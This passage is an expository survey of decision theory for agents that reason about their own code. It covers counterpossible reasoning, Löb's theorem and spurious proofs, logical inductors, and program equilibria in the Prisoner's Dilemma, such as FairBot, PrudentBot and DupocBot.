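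Demski agrees that the many matches are a major obstacle and that a satisfactory account must avoid them. He still thinks there must be a fact about which computation a system runs, partly because he thinks whether an organism is suffering depends on it. This shows what we would lose by giving up such facts, but not that they exist. He also suggests that dependence between programs might be partly subjective, as many theorists think probabilities are, though he concedes that extra indeterminacy makes a theory worse.

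### Near-copies

A predictor's model of an agent is rarely exact. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, errors weaken the dependence between the model and the agent without removing it. A theory that relies on this dependence has to specify how strong it is, and the proportion of inputs on which two programs agree is a poor measure of that strength.

One reason is that agreement can vary from input to input. A copy of the tally that ignores the twentieth lamp gives the same answer as the original for half of all strings. The two agree exactly when that lamp is off, so anyone who knows whether it was on can be certain whether they agree.

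Two programs' outputs can also agree without depending on each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin, let r be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent's program outputs "cooperate", and s the probability if it outputs "defect". With the payoffs given earlier, cooperating is worth $1,000,000r and defecting is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000s, so cooperating is better only if r − s is greater than 0.001. If the other player is instead a program that always cooperates, it agrees perfectly with an agent that cooperates, but r and s are both 1, so the agent should defect.

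MacAskill objects that the theory's advice will change abruptly somewhere between mere correlation and prediction. Suppose a physical process makes people take one box and also puts the million in box B. A functional agent takes both boxes. Now suppose the process affects the box only through an observer, who sees that the process will make someone take one box and fills box B for that reason. The functional agent presumably takes one box. We can imagine a series of cases in between, with observers who understand less and less of what they are doing. At some point in the series, a tiny change would reverse the recommendation.

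Demski replies that every theory based on expected utility has such points, because a small change in value can change which option is best. This is a good answer if dependence comes in degrees, since the recommendation then changes where r − s passes 0.001, and at that point both options are worth the same. The answer is much weaker if two systems either run the same program or do not, because a tiny physical change could then turn a $1,000 advantage for taking both boxes into a $979,000 advantage for taking one, given a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time.

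A predictor may not model the agent. In another of MacAskill's cases, the predictor knows only whether the agent is Scottish or English, and that people of one nationality tend to take one box and those of the other tend to take both. Demski suggests that even here the prediction could depend somewhat on the agent's program. Perhaps 10 per cent of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it influenced how they, and this agent, decide. If the agent's program gave a different output, theirs might too. But if 70 per cent of Scots take both boxes, 60 per cent would still do so even if that tenth all switched to one box, and the predictor would make the same prediction. The agent should then take both boxes. MacAskill thinks that accepting this result would remove much of the theory's appeal, because the argument for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her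 prediction.

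## How can a program reason about outputs it will not give?

When Demski asks what other Scots would do if the agent's program gave a different output, he may be supposing something mathematically impossible. A deterministic program gives one output on a given input, and that output is as much a mathematical fact as the product of 123 and 456. If the program returns "one box", supposing that it returns "both" contradicts that fact. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so "if it returned 'both', box B would be empty" and "if it returned 'both', box B would be full" are both true, and an agent can't use such statements to choose between its options.

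*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* calls suppositions that a program gives an output it will not give counterpossibles, and argues that agents embedded in their environments need a decision theory that can handle them. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they lack a satisfying account of such reasoning, but they consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical because people seem to manage with reasonable rules of thumb.

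The difficulty remains when the agent uses probabilities. An agent that knows its own code may be certain that it won't perform act a. *Embedded Agency* points out that the probability of any result given a is then 0/0, which is undefined. If the agent has a little doubt, the probability is defined but not necessarily useful. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that will take the best action only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits. Given that it takes the best action, it has probably been hit, so it would pay a good deal to be reset. Its estimate then reflects the damage that cosmic rays do rather than the merits of the action.

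One could replace the agent with a program that always returns the action a and see what happens. This works if the world contains only one copy of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model would still run the original program, so one would have to find and replace that copy too.

### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein let the agent find its copies by proof. Let A() be the agent's program, which returns a policy, and E() the program for the whole environment, which returns an outcome. The algorithm is:

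```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each policy p:
        if the Peano axioms prove "if A() = p, then E() = o":
            return p
return the first policy on the list
```

Blackmail is one example. A researcher has the agent's original source code and can predict perfectly what it will do. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent loses nothing if he doesn't release the virus, $100 million if he releases it and the agent pays, and $150 million if he releases it and the agent refuses.

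The algorithm first looks for a proof that some action leads to 0. If A() = "pay", the researcher foresees this and releases the virus, so there is no proof that paying leads to 0. If A() = "refuse", the researcher foresees that too and never releases the virus. It follows from the axioms that refusing leads to 0, so the algorithm returns "refuse". A causal agent that found the virus already released would pay, since losing 100 is better than losing 150.

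The environment program does not have to mention the agent by name. In a discussion of a proposal by the LessWrong writer cousin_it, a commenter describes a program for Newcomb's problem that calls agent1() and agent2(), while the agent knows its own code as agent3(). If the agent can prove that all three are equivalent, it can infer how the payoff depends on its output, even though the environment program takes no input.

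No computer can run this algorithm as it stands, because establishing that no proof exists requires a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can tell whether any computation ever stops. Soares and Fallenstein offer it as a definition of the best choice, not as a practical method. The algorithm also gives no guidance when the axioms are too weak to prove what a policy leads to, or when the outcome depends on chance.

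It can also give absurd answers about other programs. Suppose the policies High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and A() is a program that always returns Low. The axioms prove that A() is not Med, so they also prove "if A() = Med, then E() = 3". If the algorithm checks Med before High, it picks Med as the best policy. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent, and what it would mean for the rock to choose High.

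### Löb's theorem

An agent can make a similar mistake about itself because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Here □P means "the Peano axioms prove P". Löb's theorem states that if the axioms prove □P → P, they prove P. The axioms therefore prove □P → P only for sentences P that they also prove, even though □P → P means only that P is true if the axioms prove it.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists three conditions from which the theorem follows:

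- If the axioms prove P, they also prove □P.
- They prove that □(P → Q) and □P together imply □Q.
- They prove that □P implies □□P.

The proof also needs a sentence S that refers to itself and is provably equivalent to □S → P, or "if this sentence is provable, then P". The method that lets a program contain its own code also produces S.

1. Suppose S is provable. Then □S → P is provable, because it is equivalent to S. By the third condition, □S is provable as well, and so P is provable. The axioms can carry out this argument themselves, so they prove □S → □P.
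2. By assumption they prove □P → P. Combining the two, they prove □S → P.
3. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so they prove S.
4. By the first condition they then prove □S, and with step 2 they prove P.

Many formal models of agents assume that whatever an agent knows is true (□P → P for every P). *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow self-referring sentences.

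### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about the money. The agent's program A() returns 5 or 10, and the world program U() returns whatever A() returns. In *Embedded Agency*'s version, the agent searches at length for a proof that taking the five leads to one amount and taking the ten leads to a smaller one. It takes the five if it finds such a proof, and the ten otherwise.

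Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0". If P is provable and the search is long enough to find the proof, the agent takes the five. The first half of P is then true because U() returns 5. The second half is also true because A() is not 10, and an if-then statement with a false condition is true. So if P is provable, P is true.

This argument can be formalized from the axioms, so they prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem, they also prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five, because it has proved that taking the ten yields nothing.

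Benja Fallenstein first noticed that such *spurious proofs* threaten agents of this kind. The proofs contain no mistake, so checking them again doesn't help. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that receives a proof from outside and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious proof searcher can make this agent fail by giving it a valid but spurious proof.

The agent above treats its two options differently, since it looks only for proofs in favour of the five. A fairer agent would accept the first proof it found about both options and take the better one. If it checked short proofs first, it would take the ten, because the true payoffs are easy to prove, but spurious proofs can be short too. *Embedded Agency* notes that rewriting the world program to make it harder to predict lengthens the proofs of the true payoffs but hardly lengthens the spurious ones.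 Making the agent only 95 per cent sure that it faces this problem doesn't help much either, because the same argument can apply within the case it considers 95 per cent likely.

### Acting against proofs about oneself

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair known as *playing chicken with the universe*. Before the agent considers any payoffs, it checks whether the axioms prove that it will not take some action. If they do, it takes that action immediately. If the axioms prove only true statements, no such proof exists, because the agent would make the proved statement false. The agent therefore can't derive a payoff from such a proof.

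This blocks the argument about the five and the ten. The axioms prove that U() = 10 if A() = 10. A proof of P would therefore give a proof that A() is not 10, and the agent would respond by taking the ten. P would then be false, so the axioms can no longer prove □P → P in this way.

In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) finds the repair unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It's also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite itself would keep the rule. If the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs, a similar rule may give the unwanted actions only an infinitesimal probability, which does little to help it estimate their results.

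He also considers an agent that has no such rule but knows the order in which it searches. For each action, this agent goes through a list of possible payoffs and stores the first one that the axioms prove would follow. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff. He shows that the agent always stores either the true payoff or the first one on the list. If it stores a false payoff, the axioms must prove that it won't take the action. They then prove every payoff for that action, so the agent stores the first one on the list.

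In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, and the agent takes the ten if the stored payoffs are equal. There are nine ways to choose the first entries of the two lists. Benson-Tilsen's result implies that the agent fails in the two where the list for the ten starts with 0 and the list for the five starts with 5 or 10. In those cases, a proof that the agent won't take the ten would make it store 0 for the ten and at least 5 for the five, so it would take the five. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

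An agent that tries the highest possible payoff first for every action avoids this. If the axioms proved that the agent wouldn't take some action, it would store the highest payoff for that action, and would then take an action the axioms had proved it wouldn't take. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for simple agents of this kind, no other order guarantees the best result whatever the payoffs are. He calls this result small evidence that agents who know every logical consequence of their beliefs may have to limit their self-knowledge.

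The algorithm of Soares and Fallenstein has similar protection when an agent applies it to itself, because it starts with the best outcome. If it finds a proof that policy p leads to outcome o, it returns p. This makes the proof's supposition that the agent follows p true, so if the axioms are sound, o follows. The algorithm therefore won't choose a policy based on a false conclusion that it leads to a good outcome, and it looks for proofs of worse outcomes only after failing to prove better ones.

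### A consequence that is provable but seems wrong

Other researchers define such agents in *provability logic*, which has only □ and the ordinary logical connectives. An algorithm can decide whether a given formula in this logic is a theorem, so these agents don't need an oracle. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) recommends the logic for working out what another program would do in response to one's own choice.

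Even in this setting, an agent can draw a conclusion that seems wrong. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a world that pays 5 if the agent returns 2. If the agent returns 1, the world pays 10 if the Peano axioms are consistent and 0 otherwise. The agent returns 1 only if the axioms prove "if A() = 1, then U() = 10".

Almost every mathematician thinks the axioms are consistent, so returning 1 should pay 10, but the axioms prove that it would pay 0. Suppose A() = 1. Then the agent has found the proof it was searching for, and retracing the search gives a proof from the axioms that A() = 1. The axioms therefore prove that U() = 10, which implies that they are consistent. By Gödel's theorem, only inconsistent axioms can prove their own consistency, so the payoff is 0. In fact, the agent returns 2 and gets 5.

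Unlike in the earlier spurious proofs, the axioms here cannot prove that the agent won't return 1, because that would also amount to proving their own consistency. So it is not enough to rule out proofs that start from a disproved supposition. The example also counts against a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant, who works on these theories, that the length of proofs could help to identify real logical counterfactuals.

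### Uncertainty about mathematical facts

An agent that hasn't yet worked out its own output can give every option a probability above zero. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and refines those probabilities over time. The statements include unsolved conjectures and claims about the outputs of long computations or the algorithm's own probabilities.

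The algorithm works like a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. The traders are all the betting strategies that a computer can carry out reasonably fast. A *logical inductor* sets prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The prices therefore eventually reflect any pattern in the truth of statements that is simple enough for a trader to exploit. If the digits of π show no such pattern, the inductor eventually gives each decimal digit a probability of about one in ten. These guarantees apply in the long run, with no limit on how long a given probability may take to become reasonable.

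An agent could use a logical inductor to estimate its payoff from each option, then take the option with the higher estimate. Oesterheld and colleagues credit Garrabrant with showing why this fails. Suppose the agent can take either 5 or 10, and one trader starts with most of the market's money, so its bets largely set the prices. The trader bets that the agent will get 5 if it takes the 5, and 0 if it takes the 10. The agent relies on these prices and takes the 5. The trader loses nothing, because the first bet was accurate and the second is void when the agent doesn't take the 10. It can repeat these bets forever, so the agent never takes the 10, even though the market still meets every requirement for a logical inductor.

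The obvious remedy is to make the agent try each option occasionally, for example by taking any action whose probability falls below some small number ε. This resembles playing chicken, and it teaches the agent that the ten is worth more. But the trials can be disastrous, and they show only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. *Embedded Agency* describes an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read her source code. She may profit from stealing as a rare experiment that the interviewer cannot foresee, but the interviewer would not hire her if she stole habitually.

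Suppose the agent also receives a bonus of $100 times the probability, according to its own inductor just before the choice, that the agent will take the five. An agent that almost always takes the five gets about $105 each time, and one that almost always takes the ten gets about $10. But the inductor can't predict when the agent will experiment, so each experiment leaves the bonus unchanged and shows that the ten is worth $5 more. The agent learns to take the ten and loses nearly all of the bonus.

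### Agents that test promises

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid estimating what untried options would have paid. Their *boundedly rational inductive agent* faces an endless series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two requirements:

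- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested its advice and found that the rewards fell short of the promises, by a total that grows without limit.

In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1. One hypothesis always recommends the ten and predicts a reward of 1. This prediction is correct in every test, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only a limited number of times. After that, the agent's estimate must be 1. Since its estimates may not be too high on average, its average reward must approach 1, so it must take the ten almost always. A hypothesis that the ten is worth 0 can't prevent this, because a low prediction gives the agent no reason to ignore a higher one.

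Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, such as 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis number i in round n. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, so one that runs out of money can always be tested again. An agent that considers every hypothesis computable within a certain time needs only slightly more than that time itself.

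These agents learn to value unpredictable digits of π at their average. In the adversarial offer, which no omniscient agent could handle consistently, they learn to take the certain 1/2 because the other option pays 0 whenever they take it. In Newcomb's problem, they learn to take one box if doing so reliably pays a million. This requires the predictor to foresee their tests as well as their usual choices. Otherwise, an agent that normally takes both boxes will find box B empty when it tests taking one. Two such agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma can learn to cooperate, but they can also settle on many other patterns of play, and the theory doesn't determine which.

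The guarantees apply only in the long run and only to the reward from the current decision. They are little help to an agent that faces an unfamiliar problem just once. The agent also has to keep testing hypotheses that predict enough reward, which is a poor way to learn about an option that might kill it.

### An agent that can simulate its predictor

Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which more computing power can apparently harm an agent. The agent can run the predictor's program, so it learns her prediction, treats the contents of box B as settled, and takes both boxes. The predictor can't simulate the agent in full, but she can work out in general terms that it will do this, so she leaves B empty.

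*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two formal versions of Newcomb's problem. In both, the agent looks first for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then for a proof that one pays $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and takes the action in the first proof it finds. The predictor fills box B only after proving that the agent will take one box. One side uses the Peano axioms and can search all proofs. The other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but can search only proofs up to a certain length. ZFC is stronger and proves that the Peano axioms are sound.

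Suppose first that the agent uses ZFC. It can prove that it takes one box exactly when the Peano axioms prove that it does, and therefore exactly when the predictor fills B. It finds no proof that any action pays $1,001,000, but it finds a proof that taking one box pays $1,000,000, so it takes one box and gets the million.

Now suppose the agent uses the Peano axioms and the predictor uses ZFC. Her search is finite, so the agent can prove what she predicts by retracing it. If she has filled B, the agent proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and takes both. If she hasn't, the best it can prove is that taking both pays $1,000, so it still takes both. The predictor finds a short proof in ZFC that the agent takes both boxes either way, so she leaves B empty and the agent gets $1,000.

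A commenter suggests that taking both boxes may be right in the second version, because the agent cannot prove the predictor's axioms are consistent. But the commenter is still troubled that the agent can prove taking one box would pay nothing and cannot prove it would pay a million.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar weakness in a game by Vladimir Slepnev. A person and an agent that can simulate her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so she writes 9 and trusts it to adapt. The agent foresees the 9 and writes 1.

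In both problems, the agent would do better to choose its policy before simulating the other player, much as an updateless agent chooses a policy before considering what it has seen. This is harder when the agent learns a mathematical fact. In a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with a distant digit of π, an agent that has already calculated the digit would have to consult the beliefs it held before the calculation. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* suggests that an early logical inductor could leave behind a procedure for answering its later self's questions instead of a fixed table of probabilities. But the earlier self may not have thought of the situation. *Embedded Agency* concludes that an agent that has to discover new possibilities cannot leave every decision to an earlier self that knew less.

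## What can agents do if they can read each other's programs?

Drescher's and Slepnev's problems suggest that an agent can lose by working out what another agent will do. But two agents that can read each other's programs before they act may both gain, because each can make its action depend on how the other decides.

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with new payoffs. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets −1. Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Each therefore does better by defecting, and both end up with 0.

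In the 1960s the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued that rational players should cooperate even so. If each knows the other is equally rational, each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion, and both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Douglas Hofstadter later called this reasoning "superrationality". It works only if the players think alike. Players who can read each other's programs can check what the other will do instead of assuming it.

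### Submitting a program instead of a move

In a *program game*, each player submits a program. Each program receives the text of the other and then returns "cooperate" or "defect". Moshe Tennenholtz defined an equilibrium for such games in 2004. Let U₁(p, q) and U₂(p, q) be the two players' payoffs when they submit programs p and q. The pair is a *program equilibrium* if

U₁(p, q) ≥ U₁(p′, q) and U₂(p, q) ≥ U₂(p, q′)

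for all programs p′ and q′ that the players could have submitted instead.

DefectBot, which always defects, is in equilibrium with itself, because no program does better against it than one that defects. Tennenholtz gives an example of a better equilibrium, using a program now known as CliqueBot that others had described before him. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 0, because CliqueBot defects.

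Many other outcomes are possible in the same way. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its *minimax*, the lowest payoff to which an opponent can hold it (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*). In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax is 0, because a player can guarantee at least 0 by defecting and can get no more than 0 if its opponent defects. Suppose the players agree to submit the same program. The program has the first player defect half the time and the second always cooperate, but each defects if the other's program text is different. The first player's expected payoff is 2.5 and the second's is 0.5. Neither can gain by submitting a different program, because the other would then defect and leave it with at most 0.

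Repeated games have a similar theorem. According to *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007), patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain every payoff of this kind. In a program game, players need to meet only once, because each program can read the other's threat to punish before acting.

Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops, which always finish. Lance Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2009) allows any program but lowers the payoffs as the programs use more computing time. Fortnow still proves a theorem similar to Tennenholtz's.

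CliqueBot's weakness is that it cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable texts, but would have to work out in advance which programs should be on it.

### Cooperation by proof

A more flexible program would find out what its opponent will do. The obvious method is to run the opponent's program, but if both programs do this, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither finishes.

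*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if the Peano axioms prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot is *unexploitable*, meaning that no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates.

Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and mutual defection looks as consistent with that rule as mutual cooperation does. Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates and B that the second does, and let □ again mean "the axioms prove".

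1. By the definition of FairBot, the axioms prove □A → B and □B → A.
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can obtain a proof of A and a proof of B. The axioms therefore prove that □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
3. Together, these steps show that the axioms prove □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, they prove "A and B".

Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. The same argument doesn't lead them to defect, because a proof of defection has no effect on what they do and so can't make itself true. Löb's theorem also produced the spurious proof that made an agent take five dollars instead of ten, but here the self-fulfilling proof helps the players.

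Two FairBots are in equilibrium, since a player could get more than 2 only by defecting while FairBot cooperates. The argument depends only on the condition under which the programs cooperate, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages. They can even use formal systems that contradict each other, as long as both systems include a common system strong enough for the argument.

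### Looking at a third program

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could get 3. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that this is a fault, though it may look like decency, and gives the example of a person who has a cold. The virus could mutate and make the person seriously ill, but almost certainly won't, so with suitable payoffs the person is playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against a CooperateBot. Yet few people would cooperate with the virus by going out and infecting their friends.

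PrudentBot cooperates only if the Peano axioms prove that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and a stronger system, the Peano axioms plus the statement that they are consistent, proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot cooperates with every opponent, including DefectBot.

PrudentBot needs this extra statement to recognise FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If the axioms were inconsistent, they would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate with it. By Gödel's theorem, the Peano axioms, if consistent, cannot prove that this won't happen.

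A program that considers only how its opponent responds to it cannot cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot, as PrudentBot does. If such a program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return, just as CooperateBot does. The program therefore has the same evidence about both opponents and must treat them alike. To distinguish them, it has to check how they would treat another program.

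The table gives the payoff to each row's program against each column's program, with no limit on the search for proofs.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the axioms prove that two programs always act alike, FairBot and PrudentBot each respond the same way to both. They read an opponent's program only to find out its policy.

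PrudentBot does at least as well as the others against every opponent in the table except CliqueBot, but no program is best against all opponents. For any program X, someone could write another that defects against X and cooperates with everyone else. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with opponents that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that we shouldn't expect such a program to arise naturally, but offers no formal criterion for excluding it.

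### Proofs of limited length

No computer can run FairBot as defined, because its proof search might never end. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) defines a version that checks every proof of up to k characters and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates.

Two such programs cooperate with each other if k is large enough, but most people expect them to defect. A proof that the first cooperates would seem to require a proof that the second does, which would require another proof about the first, and so on until the budget runs out. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that around 95 per cent of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty predicted defection.

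Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and suppose a formal system proves that, for every k, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k characters. The system then proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. In the FairBot case, p(k) states that two FairBots with budget k cooperate. The condition holds because finding a proof of that statement makes them cooperate.

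The proof fits the budget because one general argument covers every large k. Applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing k in binary, and even a trillion takes only 40 digits. As k grows, the budget soon exceeds the length of the proof.

The two programs can cooperate even if their texts and budgets differ. Critch proves that they do if each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other cooperates, and if their budgets are large enough. Each budget must also grow with the length of the opponent's text, since proofs about a longer program can be longer.

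Critch argues that classical game theory misdescribes such players. Suppose two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither answer can affect the other, yet neither program could gain 1 by printing "defect" instead, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A program that printed "defect" would have had a different text, and FairBot would have responded to that text. The benefit of cooperating therefore comes before a program has worked out its own answer.

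Classical game theory can accommodate part of this, because a program equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a game whose moves are programs. Submitting FairBot can cause the opponent's program to cooperate. It is a mistake to treat the program's output as a separate choice made after the opponent has read the program. Critch, Dennis and Russell raise the more practical difficulty that an equilibrium between designers assumes they can foresee how their programs will interact, yet most experts fail to predict what two copies of a very short program will do.

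### DupocBot and CupodBot

The FairBot with a budget is also called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Critch and colleagues pair it with CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof, within k characters, that its opponent will defect. With a budget of 10 characters, CupodBot cooperates even with DefectBot because no proof is that short, but with a billion characters it finds a proof and defects.

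CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. With large proof-search budgets, two CupodBots defect against each other while two DupocBots cooperate, even though CupodBot looks more generous because it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. A proof that the CupodBots defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

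Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot and CupodBot would cooperate. Symmetry supports this conjecture but doesn't prove it. Each program is the other with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, so they should take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it would be the one to defect. But exchanging the words in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker, and in some formal systems a proof about cooperation might be shorter than the corresponding proof about defection.

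Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, build a formal system in which this cannot happen. They add to the Peano axioms a symbol for each of the two actions, and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. They measure a proof's length by its number of symbols. Swapping the two action symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. They also choose names for programs so that the same swap turns a program's name into the name of its mirror image.

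The result follows in four steps.

1. A program's search succeeds exactly when its mirror image's search does. If both players switch to the mirror images of their programs, both actions are therefore reversed.
2. Suppose DupocBot takes action x against CupodBot, and CupodBot takes action y. After the switch, the first player has CupodBot and takes the opposite of x.
3. The two programs are still playing each other, only from different seats, so CupodBot must still take y. This means that y is the opposite of x.
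4. If DupocBot cooperated, it would have proved that CupodBot cooperates too, which contradicts step 3. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates.

With the payoffs above, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1, whatever budget they share. Duclaux and colleagues checked this result with Lean, software for verifying mathematical proofs. The result applies to their formal system, and a system that treats the two actions differently would need another argument.

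They also correct a mistake about a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues had stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but with a large enough budget it defects against any given opponent. A proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the if-then statement, because the first half would be false, and so DIMCID would defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so DIMCID goes wrong in the same way as the agent that took the five dollars.

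### Why a failed search is hard to prove

DupocBot defects against CupodBot, but CupodBot fails to find a proof that DupocBot defects. DupocBot defects only because its own proof search fails, and proving that a search fails can take more symbols than the search was allowed to consider.

Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a program called AntiBot, which plays against a copy of itself. AntiBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would find it and cooperate, and the system would have proved something false. So there is no such proof, the search fails, and AntiBot defects, but every proof that it defects is longer than k symbols. This shows that k symbols are not always enough to prove what a program does after a failed search of that length.

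Some pairings remain unsettled. A program called CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent's text is CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. It finds no such proof against DupocBot, so it cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove within its budget that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. To do that, it must prove that CupodTrollBot's search, which has the same budget, fails. If that proof is short enough, both programs get 2; otherwise, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodTrollBot gets −1.

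Nobody knows whether DupocBot finds the proof. If it did, the formal system could prove in about k symbols that no proof of up to about k symbols leads to a contradiction. Whether a system can prove this so briefly is an open question in logic. Duclaux and colleagues examined twelve programs, which form 78 possible pairings, including each program with itself. The outcomes of nine pairings depend on questions of this kind. Similarly, a PrudentBot with a budget can be written, but nobody knows whether it would cooperate with itself or with DupocBot.

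When proofs are limited, the choice between two programs can therefore matter even if they have the same policy. Suppose someone rewrote CupodTrollBot to compare the two texts directly. With large budgets it would act as before, but DupocBot could easily prove that the new version cooperates. Critch and colleagues point out that DupocBot cooperates only when it can verify that its opponent will, so an opponent whose code is too complicated to analyse gains nothing by cooperating.

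### Running the other program after all

Even a limited search for proofs can take far too long. With an alphabet of only two symbols, a program that checks strings in alphabetical order may still have to go through more than 10^30 strings of 100 characters. Critch and colleagues suggest checking likely proofs first. If two DupocBots began with the proof that they cooperate, they would finish in a fraction of a second. But this works only if the designer anticipates which proof the program will need.

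In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) returns to simulation and uses randomness to prevent the endless regress. The program, ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates immediately with probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent's program playing against it and copies the resulting action.

When two of these programs meet, each run has probability ε of being the last in the chain of simulations. The chain therefore ends with probability one and takes 1/ε runs on average, or ten if ε is 0.1. The last program cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players cooperate.

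This pair is stable if ε is small enough. A player who cooperates with probability x, against an opponent who cooperates with probability y, expects 3y − x. Against ε-grounded FairBot, y is ε + (1 − ε)x, so the player expects

3ε + (2 − 3ε)x.

If ε is at most 2/3, no value of x gives the player more than the 2 it gets by always cooperating. A player who always defects gets 3ε, which is only 0.3 if ε is 0.1. If ε is above 2/3, the program so often cooperates without looking that a player who always defects gets more than 2.

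The program is not entirely safe, because it loses ε on average against DefectBot. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the simulations longer.

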